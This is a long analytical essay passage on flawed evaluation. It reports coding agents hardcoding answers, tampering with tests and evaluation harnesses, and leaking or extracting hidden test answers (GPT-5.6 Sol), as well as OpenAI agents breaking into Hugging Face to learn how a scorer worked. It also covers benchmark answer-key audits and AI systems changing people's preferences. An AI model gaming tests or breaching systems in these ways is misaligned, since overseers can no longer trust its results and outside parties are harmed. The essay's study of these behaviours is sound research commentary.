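| Modified testing files, 145 unambiguous problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Hardcoded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Modified testing files, 9 ambiguous problems | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 hardcoded its solutions to one of 145 unambiguous problems and four of nine ambiguous ones. Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but all three agents hardcoded more often when the tests were defective. In some of these problems, an agent could hardly pass any other way.

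Gemini was the only agent to modify a testing file, and its program also passed the original script. Sonnet 4 wrote partial solutions to 20.7 percent of the unambiguous problems, such as programs that handle small inputs properly but return a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues counted these separately because a partial solution may be the best the agent could do.

GPT-5 hardcoded answers far less often on impossible contest problems than on ambiguous ones. Gabor and colleagues put its rate in the comparable ImpossibleBench setup at around zero. They suggest that models may be more likely to hardcode an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong.

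Defective tests also turn up in training. Wang and colleagues found a task whose test required a misspelled message, so a program that spelled it correctly would fail. They found another whose tests had nothing to do with the bug. A model that trains on many such tasks gets no reward for correct work and may get one for a shortcut. Wang and colleagues use an AI reviewer to filter out these tasks.

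### Changing the tests or the machinery that runs them

*The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026, distinguishes two kinds of tampering by coding agents. "Test-oracle tampering" changes what counts as a correct result, for example by weakening a test or replacing its expected output. "Evaluation-harness tampering" changes the setup around the tests, such as the settings that select which tests run or how long each may take.

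Evaluation-harness tampering is easier to miss than test-oracle tampering because it leaves the test files identical to the originals. It was also more common in an automated review of training attempts by Qwen-Turbo, which found harness tampering in 8.25 percent of attempts and test-oracle tampering in 3.69 percent.

Attempts that tampered with tests passed 47 percent of the time and those that tampered with the machinery passed 41 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for all attempts. The rates may be lower because the team had already blocked the most effective ways to tamper, or because the model tampered mostly on bugs it couldn't fix. Still, about 1.7 percent of all attempts passed after changing the tests, and about 3.4 percent after changing the machinery. Without some correction, training would reinforce those attempts along with the legitimate ones.

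To correct this, the team added a monitor that examines everything the model does during an attempt and reduces the reward for suspicious behaviour. They designed it mainly to catch the model looking up the published fix, which had raised its pass rate. Across three versions of SWE-bench, passes that triggered the monitor fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent of attempts, while other passes rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent.

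The total pass rate therefore fell from about 69 to 61 percent, although the model was apparently fixing more bugs honestly. On test results alone, the monitored model would have looked worse. But the team used the same kind of monitor to train the model and to measure the improvement, so some of the measured drop in cheating could reflect shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. The team did check new attempts for such shortcuts during training.

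### Rates for newer models

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* that Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, cheated on 27 percent of a set of impossible contest problems from ImpossibleBench. When they added written principles against cheating to its instructions, the rate fell to 2 percent. They also reduced it to 3 percent or less by adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, in some cases without making it noticeably worse at the original, solvable problems. They expect written principles to work less well in long sessions, where a model may lose track of its instructions.

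That is only one model, so it can't show whether the leading systems have improved. The May 2026 edition of EvilGenie includes newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all the models they tested. Anthropic's reasoning models did hardcode or tamper less as they became more capable, but they also solved more of the problems, so Gabor and colleagues warn that the cheating may have moved to harder tasks.

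AI models' ability to pass tests with wrong code and their inclination to do so can change in different directions. Rajan asked models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 percent of the tasks, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8 percent. The models were told to do this, so these 2026 figures don't show how often either would do it unasked. In a separate check of 1,344 passing solutions on the public leaderboard of a benchmark called DeepSWE, Rajan's AI reviewer judged 12 (0.9 percent) to be wrong.

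A cheating rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test. GPT-5 hardcoded answers on 0.7 percent of EvilGenie's unambiguous problems and cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. Gabor and colleagues note that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found cheating in 18 of 789 GPT-5 attempts (2.3 percent) on its own tasks in August 2025. None of these figures measures how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary use.

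Systems may also attack a scoring process from outside the folder. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) concluded that they seemed to do this mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent would need that knowledge to tamper with a scorer, although learning how a scorer works doesn't itself change it.

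### Did the model cheat or misread the request?

Programmers often edit tests for good reasons. If a shop raises its delivery charge from £3 to £4, somebody should update a test that expects £3. Tests also contain mistakes. A model that edits a test may be doing what a good colleague would do, so counting every edited test as cheating would wrongly include some legitimate edits.

In one of ImpossibleBench's own examples, the researchers had altered a test so that it required the opposite of the correct result. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed it back and left a comment explaining why. This broke an explicit instruction not to modify the tests, but the restored test was correct. Gabor and colleagues argue that many ImpossibleBench cases are like this and that the behaviour is arguably desirable.

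That defence works better for some models than for others. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, where a model could pass by restoring the correct answer, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models mostly wrote code that gave the wrong answer for the particular case in the test. Writing such code does not repair the test, so most of GPT-5's 76 percent is hard to excuse in this way.

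Whether editing a test counts as tampering also depends on what the user asked for. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with a reward function as breaking conditions that the user assumes will hold, such as the agent leaving its source code alone. If the user asks for a new delivery charge and updated tests, editing the tests breaks no such condition. But if she has said not to touch them, even a correct edit breaks one, and the model should have reported the mistake in the tests instead.

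A model might also misread which instruction matters more. The loosest instructions in ImpossibleBench were to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The model couldn't do both, so it had to guess what the user would prefer. If misreading is the cause, clearer instructions should stop the behaviour. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 percent under a looser wording to 1 percent under the strictest, which fits a misreading fairly well. Misreading is a weaker explanation for o3's remaining 33 percent and GPT-5's 54 percent on the real bugs, though the model may have lost track of the instruction in a long task.

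The edited test is better evidence than the wording. Suppose a function should return 2, the faulty test checks for 3, and the model's program returns 5. The user can run the edited test on the reference solution and on a program known to be wrong. If the model changed the 3 to 2, the reference passes and the wrong program fails, so the edit was a repair. If it deleted the check, both pass and the test is useless. If it changed the 3 to 5, the reference fails and the model's wrong program passes, as with the pupil who wrote 54 into the key.

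A bad edit to a test can be an honest mistake. Rajan asked AI models to write tests that would reject wrong fixes, and 61.9 percent of those tests also rejected the correct fix, even though the models had no score of their own to protect. An edit that makes the model's own program pass is more suspicious, especially if this happens repeatedly, because honest mistakes should sometimes make the program fail.

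Fresh inputs are more useful for detecting code that works around the tests. A program based on a misunderstanding of the task will usually give wrong answers consistently, while a hardcoded one does well on the inputs it was written for and badly on others. In EvilGenie, none of the hardcoded solutions to unambiguous problems passed all the tests the researchers had kept back. Three of Sonnet 4's partial solutions did, so passing unseen tests doesn't prove that a program is correct.

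The model's own explanation is weaker evidence. One ImpossibleBench task was to make a program stop using some outdated setting names, but the altered test required the program to prefer an old name over a new one. Claude Opus 4.1 passed the test and said it was preserving compatibility with older software. Another Claude model checking for cheating accepted this explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus 4.1 had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse.

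What the model wrote while working can sometimes show whether it misread the instructions. If it wrote that a test contradicts the instructions, wrote code to satisfy the test anyway and then reported that it had followed the instructions, it did not misread them. But the reader has to read the whole record. Meek and colleagues found passages labelled as cheating in which the model had only considered a shortcut, and in some of them it then rejected the shortcut.

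## What if the answer key was wrong?

Coding agents sometimes edit tests that are wrong, and answer keys can be wrong too. Suppose a teacher's key gives 63 for 8×8 and a pupil has written 64. When the teacher corrects the key, the pupil gains a mark. It would be absurd to object, because the new score is a more accurate measure of what he knows.

This is the most serious practical objection to the criticism. The extra mark still doesn't mean his arithmetic improved, but somebody has to check the key to show that the new score is misleading, because a change made after the marking doesn't prove it.

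Researchers have checked the answer keys of several AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing machine-learning systems. They found more mistakes than most people would expect.

### Errors in MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a popular set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students helped collect the questions from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, a set they called MMLU-Redux. The experts found errors in more than 9 percent of these 5,700 questions, and the researchers estimate that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions have errors.

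The errors were spread very unevenly across subjects. In Virology, 57 of the 100 questions had errors, and in about a third the key gave the wrong answer. One Virology item recommended sending the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. A Formal Logic question treated one formula as right and another as wrong, though they differed only by a pair of unnecessary brackets.

Changing the answer key can't fix every error. If the key says C and the right answer is B, changing the letter fixes it, and if two options are right, the key can accept both. But some questions had no correct option, and an econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that wasn't there. Those questions have to be rewritten or dropped.

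Gema and colleagues also compared ten leading models on all the questions and on the sound ones alone, and report that the rankings changed. In their most striking example, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth among the ten in Virology to a four-way tie for first. They report the rise as 16th to first, which overstates it because the 16th place comes from a much longer list of models. Only 43 sound Virology questions remained, so the top score (0.93) and the bottom score (0.86) in the new ranking are three questions apart.

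Faulty questions can't explain another of their examples. In Human Sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 0.91 to 0.43 when only sound questions counted. A model with 91 right answers out of 100 could fall that far only if more than 80 of the questions were faulty, and even Virology had only 57. Something else must have differed between the two runs. The answer key does contain errors, but these rankings are weaker evidence of the errors' effect than they appear to be.

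In Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the key during training. Professional Law has another plausible explanation, since many of its questions don't say that they are about American law, and a model that assumes they are will match the key. The Formal Logic result is harder to explain without memorisation. If a model has memorised wrong answers, correcting the key should lower its score.

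### How a hard exam collects wrong answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a much harder benchmark of 2,500 questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, used one of its own AI agents and human experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers to these questions and supported about 50 percent. Whether the other 20 percent were correct depended on how one read the question.

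Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18 percent. Both checks found a serious problem, but their different results show that correcting a key also involves judgement.

Ríos traces the errors to how the makers chose their questions. They wanted an exam that current AI models would fail, so they kept a question only if the models didn't give the official answer. But a model can miss the official answer because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong.

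Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions for an exam, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. The exam's makers discard every question on which the models' answer matches the key. The models solve 80 percent of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 190. They match the wrong answer on five of the faulty questions, which leaves 45. The exam now has 235 questions, and the filtering has raised its error rate from 5 percent to 19 percent.

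Careful review could have removed most of the 45. But the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse has since released a smaller set of questions that it vetted.

### The same models on two versions of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The hardest, called Tier 4, are research-level. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch promised to publish new scores once humans had checked the flagged problems.

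An early human review found faults in about one FrontierMath problem in twenty, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a consultancy's blog. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* later reported errors in 42 percent of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

It mattered that humans checked the flags. If an AI reviewer flags a key as wrong whenever its own answer differs, and the benchmark's owners then adopt that answer, they are doing what the pupil did with 7×8.

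Scores on the new version were "higher across the board" and the rankings were similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The size of the effect is clearest in models with a Tier 4 score on both versions. The old scores for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and their new scores come from Epoch AI's results page *GPT-5.2*. Both GPT-5.5 scores come from Digital Applied.

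| Model | Old Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 72.5% |

GPT-5.2 was the same model in June as in January, but anyone who compared its old score in January with its new one in June might have thought that OpenAI had nearly doubled its ability at mathematics.

Epoch keeps two Tier 4 problems public and scores models on the rest, which numbered 48 before the correction and 41 after. GPT-5.2's score rose from 17 percent (8 of 48) to 32 percent (13 of 41). If the seven removed problems were all ones GPT-5.2 had failed, removing them raised its score to about 20 percent, and the five extra successes account for the other 12 points.

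The same arithmetic doesn't quite work for GPT-5.5, which began with 17 out of 48. Epoch corrected only twelve Tier 4 problems, so even if GPT-5.5 had failed all twelve before and solved them all afterwards, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71 percent. Digital Applied gives 72.5 percent, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75. The correction may therefore explain most of the rise but not all of it, and the rest could be luck or a difference in settings. Settings can matter a lot. In November 2025, Epoch began letting models use ten times as much text on each problem, so a run from before then isn't strictly comparable with a later one.

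A smaller correction in January 2026 shows how to rescore old results after finding a mistake. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes faults in two problems. The first was in the program that marked the answers, so Epoch marked the old answers again, and five models or settings gained a point. The second was in the problem's wording. The models had answered a different question, so marking their answers again would not have helped. Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10 percent, and only two solved it.

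Epoch found a similar mistake in one of its public problems. The key gave the answer to the question that the author had meant to ask, but several models had correctly answered the question as worded.

These corrections make the scores more believable. Epoch AI found faults in 19 of the 50 problems on the old Tier 4. If each of those faults made the answer in the key impossible to reach, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent. Epoch AI records a best score of 100 percent on the corrected version, which would be very unlikely if the key still had many mistakes.

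### The one-sided audit

Epoch's 2026 review covered the whole benchmark. A pupil who wants a better mark has no reason to be so thorough. He will look for mistakes in the key on the questions he got wrong, and appeal. He will probably not report mistakes that gave him marks he didn't deserve.

A one-sided audit means checking an answer key only on the questions marked wrong. Even if every correction is right, the final score can be less accurate than the original.

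Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on ten of them. A model correctly answers 72 of the 90 questions for which the key is right. On the other ten, it gives the correct answer three times, the key's wrong answer six times, and a different wrong answer once. Its score under the original key is 72 + 6 = 78.

The company that made the model then checks the 22 questions it failed. It finds four mistakes in the key, and the model had answered three of those questions correctly. The company corrects the key and reports 81. An auditor who checked all 100 questions would also find the six marks that the model got for wrong answers, and would report 75.

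| The model's answers | Number | Original key | Audit of failures only | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, on a sound question | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| True answer, on a faulty question | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The key's wrong answer, on a faulty question | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Any other wrong answer | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 78 | 81 | 75 |

The true figure is 75. The faulty key was 3 points too generous, and the partly corrected one is 6 points too generous.

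More generally, let *a* be the number of faulty questions on which the model gives the true answer, and *b* the number on which it gives the key's wrong answer. If the original score is S, the true score is S + *a* − *b*. A one-sided audit gives S + *a*, which is too high by *b*, while the original score is off by the difference between *a* and *b*. The audit therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if *a* is more than twice *b*. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 6, it increases the error from 3 to 6.

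That condition is easy to meet on some tests and hard on others. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a twelve-digit number and the key has the wrong one, hardly any model will produce the same wrong number by accident, so b is close to zero and checking only the failures does little harm. In a multiple-choice test with four options, even a random guess matches a wrong key a quarter of the time. A model that has memorised the key will match it nearly every time, so a one-sided audit finds almost nothing and leaves all the undeserved marks in place.

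If a company corrects only the questions that its own model failed, it can give that model an advantage even when it applies the corrected key to everybody's models. Suppose a rival model is exactly as good. Like the company's model, it is right on 72 sound questions, and on the ten faulty ones it gives three true answers and six that match the key, but on different questions. Both models start with 78. The company now corrects the four faulty questions that its own model failed, and its model gains three marks and rises to 81. On those four, the rival had given the key's wrong answer three times and the true answer once, so it loses three marks, gains one and drops to 76. The two equally good models are now 5 points apart, although every correction is accurate.

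Reviewers checking the answer key should also check the questions the model got right, or a random sample of them if there are too many. They should preferably not know how any model answered, because otherwise they may look harder for mistakes when a favourite model has lost a mark.

### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, uses the tests that came with each original fix as its answer key. In the standard version, the model works from a description of the bug and has to pass all of the tests without seeing them.

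OpenAI tried to clean up this benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that 1,699 of the tasks were each reviewed by three software engineers. OpenAI kept 500 and called the result SWE-bench Verified.

The audit covered more than the tasks a model had failed, but the faults OpenAI lists from the original benchmark all tend to lower scores. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some descriptions were too vague, and some tests could fail because of the computer they ran on. A test so weak that it accepts a bad fix tends to raise scores. Reviewers can check every task and still skew the result if they look mainly for one kind of mistake.

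By early 2026 the best scores were rising more slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4 percent.

In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow. One task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, and the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A programmer who fixed the problem but gave the function a different name would fail. In another 26, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

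The 59.4 percent error rate applies to the audited sample, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The sample consists of problems that a good model kept failing, and a model is especially likely to fail when the test is faulty, so the rate should be higher there than elsewhere, as in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit does establish that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent, are faulty. If 5 percent of the other 362 are faulty too, that adds 18 and brings the total to 20 percent, but nobody can derive that 5 percent from this audit.

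We also can't tell from the sample how many passes were undeserved, because it leaves out the tasks that o3 passed reliably. And a faulty test doesn't prove that the model's answer was right. In the arithmetic quiz, correcting the key to 64 was enough to show that a pupil who wrote 64 was right. But a test that requires the name `get_annotation` will reject both good and bad fixes that use another name, so somebody would have to read each rejected fix and decide whether it worked before awarding the points.

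Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, and 70 of its 100 failures are on faulty tasks. A company could announce that the model really scored 94 percent. That would be a one-sided audit, and a careless one, because the company would be assuming that all 70 fixes were good.

Instead, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same. Its second reason was evidence that models had already been exposed to the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them needed a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

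OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of at least some tasks or fixes. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini recited a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number.

These 31 passes resemble the six undeserved marks in the example, except that a fix using `edit_only` does work. But if the description doesn't contain enough information to pass the test, a pass mostly shows that the model had memorized the answer. An audit that awarded points for unfair failures but left these passes alone would have credited the models for both faults in the tests and memorized answers.

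Dropping a benchmark can also be self-serving. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5.2 scored 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77, so OpenAI was retiring a test on which a competitor was slightly ahead. I give this concern little weight because OpenAI published examples of memorised answers from its own model as well as its rivals', and anyone can read the faulty tests.

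 The suspicion would carry more weight if OpenAI had kept that evidence to itself.

Its recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, turned out to have similar problems. NeuronFeed, a news summary site, reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks.

Other auditors have looked for the opposite mistake, tests that are too lenient. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor examined Terminal-Bench 2, whose makers had spent an average of three hours reviewing each task. Claude Opus 4.5 rated how well the tests covered each task, and the blogger reviewed the 15 tasks with the lowest ratings. Ten had real gaps, two were fine, and three were too specialised to judge. In one of the ten, an agent was supposed to recover lost changes to a website and merge them, but it could pass by copying files left in another folder. Because this audit looked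 only for lenient tests, acting on it alone would tend to lower scores.

It isn't always obvious which tests are too strict. *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, by jonathanpgabor, describes GPT-5 mini writing a small version of git, the program that programmers use to keep track of changes. The result passed some simple tests but let users change files outside the project's folder, which is dangerous. The instructions hadn't forbidden this, so a new test for it would penalize the model for breaking a rule it was never given, yet a good programmer would have thought of the rule without being told. Such a test is too strict if the goal is to measure how well a model follows instructions, but not if the goal is to measure how well it programs. The tests in the SWE-bench task with the two extra bugs are too strict for either goal, because no programmer could have guessed that they would cover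 those bugs.

### One model, three scoring rules

A result can also change greatly when every task is sound and people disagree only about how to score what the model did. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's set of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time.

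GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some of its intermediate submissions, it hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
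|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the model's behaviour is the same in all three.

Suppose ten tasks each take a person eight hours, and a model completes four without cheating, cheats on three and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40 percent of the time, so its time horizon is under eight hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70 percent of the time, and its horizon is over eight hours. If the three tasks it cheated on are excluded, it succeeds on four of seven, or 57 percent, and its horizon is still over eight hours.

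How far above depends on the longer tasks, and only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. When a model appears to succeed on most of the available tasks, the estimate extrapolates far beyond their lengths, and changing a few verdicts can move it by days.

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have managed the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for skill in breaking into tests, which is real but isn't what the tasks were designed to measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts is neutral only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. If it cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do, leaving them out overstates its ability. Doing so also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks.

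The choice of rule affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would appear far ahead of both. A company that wanted a record could have picked the most generous rule after seeing the results and reported only the number it produced.

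METR kept its usual rule, published the other two estimates alongside the one it produced, and said that none of the three was a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR instead judged the model's ability from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models. Those benchmark scores came from OpenAI, so they are less independent than METR's own measurement would have been.

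## What if there is no goal apart from the test?

The criticism of the pupil with the answer key assumes that the goal is distinct from the score. Whether he knows his tables doesn't depend on the key, so a score based on the key can be wrong. For some tests, it is hard to find a goal separate from the score. In chess, for example, the rules define what counts as winning. And if a good life is one in which people get what they want, then the answer key is their wants, which can change.

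### Changing the rules of a game

A chess player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the other king so that it can't escape. If a player has no legal move but his king isn't under attack, the game is a draw by stalemate. Suppose two friends agree before they start that forcing a stalemate counts as a win. They are then playing a slightly different game, and whoever forces a stalemate really wins it.

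Philosophers call rules like these constitutive, because they create the activity they apply to. Regulative rules apply to something people could do without them, as a speed limit applies to driving. *Let 'em Play*, a series of blog posts on law and sport, discusses baseball, where the umpire calls a "ball" when a pitch misses the strike zone and the batter doesn't swing. The call isn't a penalty for an offence, since throwing a ball wide of a plate isn't wrong outside baseball.

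Now suppose the friends play by the ordinary rules, and one of them forces a stalemate and then announces that stalemates count as wins. He hasn't won at chess, and he hasn't won the other game either, because his opponent wasn't playing it. She may even have been aiming for stalemate, since a losing player often does so to save a draw.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. In an ordinary game, the scorer's ruling may be final but can still be mistaken, because he is supposed to apply a scoring rule. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that Hart accepted that judges have some discretion but denied that this turns law into scorer's discretion. Players of that game would have nothing to practise except pleasing the scorer. A standard that somebody rewrites after every performance has the same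 defect, as does Wittgenstein's diary.

Even in an ordinary game, people often take the score as a sign of something else. Suppose a football league widens the goal frames and the average number of goals per match rises from 2.5 to 3.5. If the league wanted livelier matches, it may have got them. But a commentator who takes the rise as evidence that strikers have improved is making a mistake, because the two averages come from different standards.

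### Which official labels are like this?

Kwak (2017) points out in *What's in a Game?* that Hart and the philosopher John Searle both used games to explain institutions. Some official labels work like the rules of a game. If a parliament lowers the voting age from 18 to 16, every 16-year-old citizen becomes a voter, and nobody would accuse the government of faking the rise in voters.

Other labels are correct only if some further fact is true. In Oklahoma, a proficient pupil is supposed to be ready for the next grade. If a child with that label can't follow the next year's lessons, the label is wrong, however carefully the state applied its cut score. A useful check for this kind of label is whether it could be wrong even if officials followed every step of their procedure.

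Many labels both give their holder a status and serve as evidence of something else. A driving licence permits its holder to drive, and it is also evidence that she can drive safely. Suppose the government drops parking from the driving test and the pass rate rises from 50 to 60 percent. The extra drivers are legally licensed, but they may not be able to park.

People who defend a lower standard can exploit this double meaning. Oklahoma's reviewers were right that there is no "true" pass mark, and the state may decide who gets the label, but that doesn't mean it may decide who is ready for fourth grade. Britain's claimant count had the same double meaning when people quoted it as the number of people looking for work.

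### The fox and the grapes

A person's own preferences are a harder case. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* uses a common definition, on which a preference is satisfied if the world is as the person prefers, even if they never find out. Preference utilitarians hold that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, so they score the state of the world against those preferences. The score can rise because the world changes to fit the preferences or because the preferences change to fit the world.

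Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made this problem famous. The title of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) comes from the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. In his preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton observes that the fable doesn't quite fit the problem, because the grapes aren't sour and the fox has a false belief about them. If he had simply stopped wanting them, he would have made no mistake. Elster calls a want that has adjusted in this way to what is available an adaptive preference.

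In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* (reissued in 2016), Elster asks why a society should base its decisions on what people want if people tend to want what they can get. On the utilitarian view, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm because he doesn't want them, but the reason he doesn't want them is that he expects never to have them.

As Holton explains, Elster has two objections to utilitarianism here. One is that the theory can no longer guide a choice. Suppose a council can build either a library or a swimming pool, and residents will come to prefer whichever it builds. Everybody would end up satisfied either way, so the council can't use satisfaction to decide. The other objection is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

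Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from character planning, in which people deliberately shape what they want. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptation, on Elster's account, as a non-conscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Suppose a runner injures her knee and can't race again. If she comes to think that running was always boring, she is adapting, like the fox. If she admits that she loved it, takes up swimming and works at caring less about races, she is planning her character. She knows what she has lost and can reconsider if her knee heals.

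But character planning has limits. Elster admits in his preface that his earlier work was too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own characters. Some states arise only as by-products of doing something else. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and nobody becomes spontaneous by trying. The pupil can cross out an entry in the key in a second, but the runner may need years to stop wanting to race, if she can stop at all.

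Awareness doesn't make every change a good one either. A woman with a cruel husband could knowingly train herself to expect nothing better.

### The Stoic reply

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised people to want things to happen as they do happen. A critic could say that this applies the pupil's trick to a whole life. Suppose a woman wants ten things, has four of them, and trains herself to stop wanting the other six. She goes from having 40 percent of what she wants to having 100 percent, but she still has the same four things.

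A Stoic could answer that her life has still changed, because six unmet wants used to make her miserable and no longer do. Changing the answer key didn't change the pupil's arithmetic, but a want is part of the person who has it, so losing one can change how she feels.

The ancient Stoics' bolder answer was that virtue is the only real good, and that wealth and reputation don't make a life better. If they were right, the woman was wrong to think she needed the six things, and giving them up is like correcting a wrong answer from 63 to 64 in a teacher's key. Elster begins the title chapter with Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's words would be good Buddhism if he had seen through the illusion of desire, but that he got the same result from an illusion about the grapes.

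I think both answers work, but only because they bring back a goal distinct from the score. In one the goal is peace of mind, and in the other it is the truth about what is worth wanting. Somebody who believes that getting what we want is all that matters can't use either answer. If he measures the share of wants satisfied, dropping six wants is as good as fulfilling them. If he counts satisfied wants, the number stays at four and the woman has gained nothing by dropping the rest.

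The advice to stop wanting what you can't have is also safest for things that nobody can change. People who have stopped wanting something won't look for a way to get it, and anyone who could provide it has a reason to praise their contentment. An employer, for example, might prefer teaching workers Stoicism to raising their wages.

### When a system changes what people want

Somebody else can also change a person's wants and then take credit for satisfying them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies how AI systems might do this. Developers usually train a system as if a person's preferences were fixed. In the paper's model, a person has a different reward function for each state of mind, and the system's actions can change which state the person is in. The system can then change the person who gives the scores while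 leaving the scoring procedure alone, unlike a coding agent that tampers with its reward by changing the tests.

In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, but he hates living as one. His AI assistant can encourage him to write or leave him alone.

Suppose, with simpler numbers than theirs, that the assistant makes this choice in each of three months. Derek writes poetry only in the months when it encourages him. He values any month of poetry at 10 while he isn't writing and at −10 while he is. He always values a month without poetry at 0.

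| Plan | Judged by what he wants at the start | Judged by what he wants in the last month | Judged each month by what he wants that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him for three months | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Encourage him for two months, then stop | 20 | 20 | −20 |

Three months of poetry is the best plan judged by what Derek wants at the start. Two months of poetry and then a stop is the best plan judged by what he wants in the last month, because by then his ambition has returned and he looks back on the poetry with pleasure. Leaving him alone is the best plan by the month-by-month standard.

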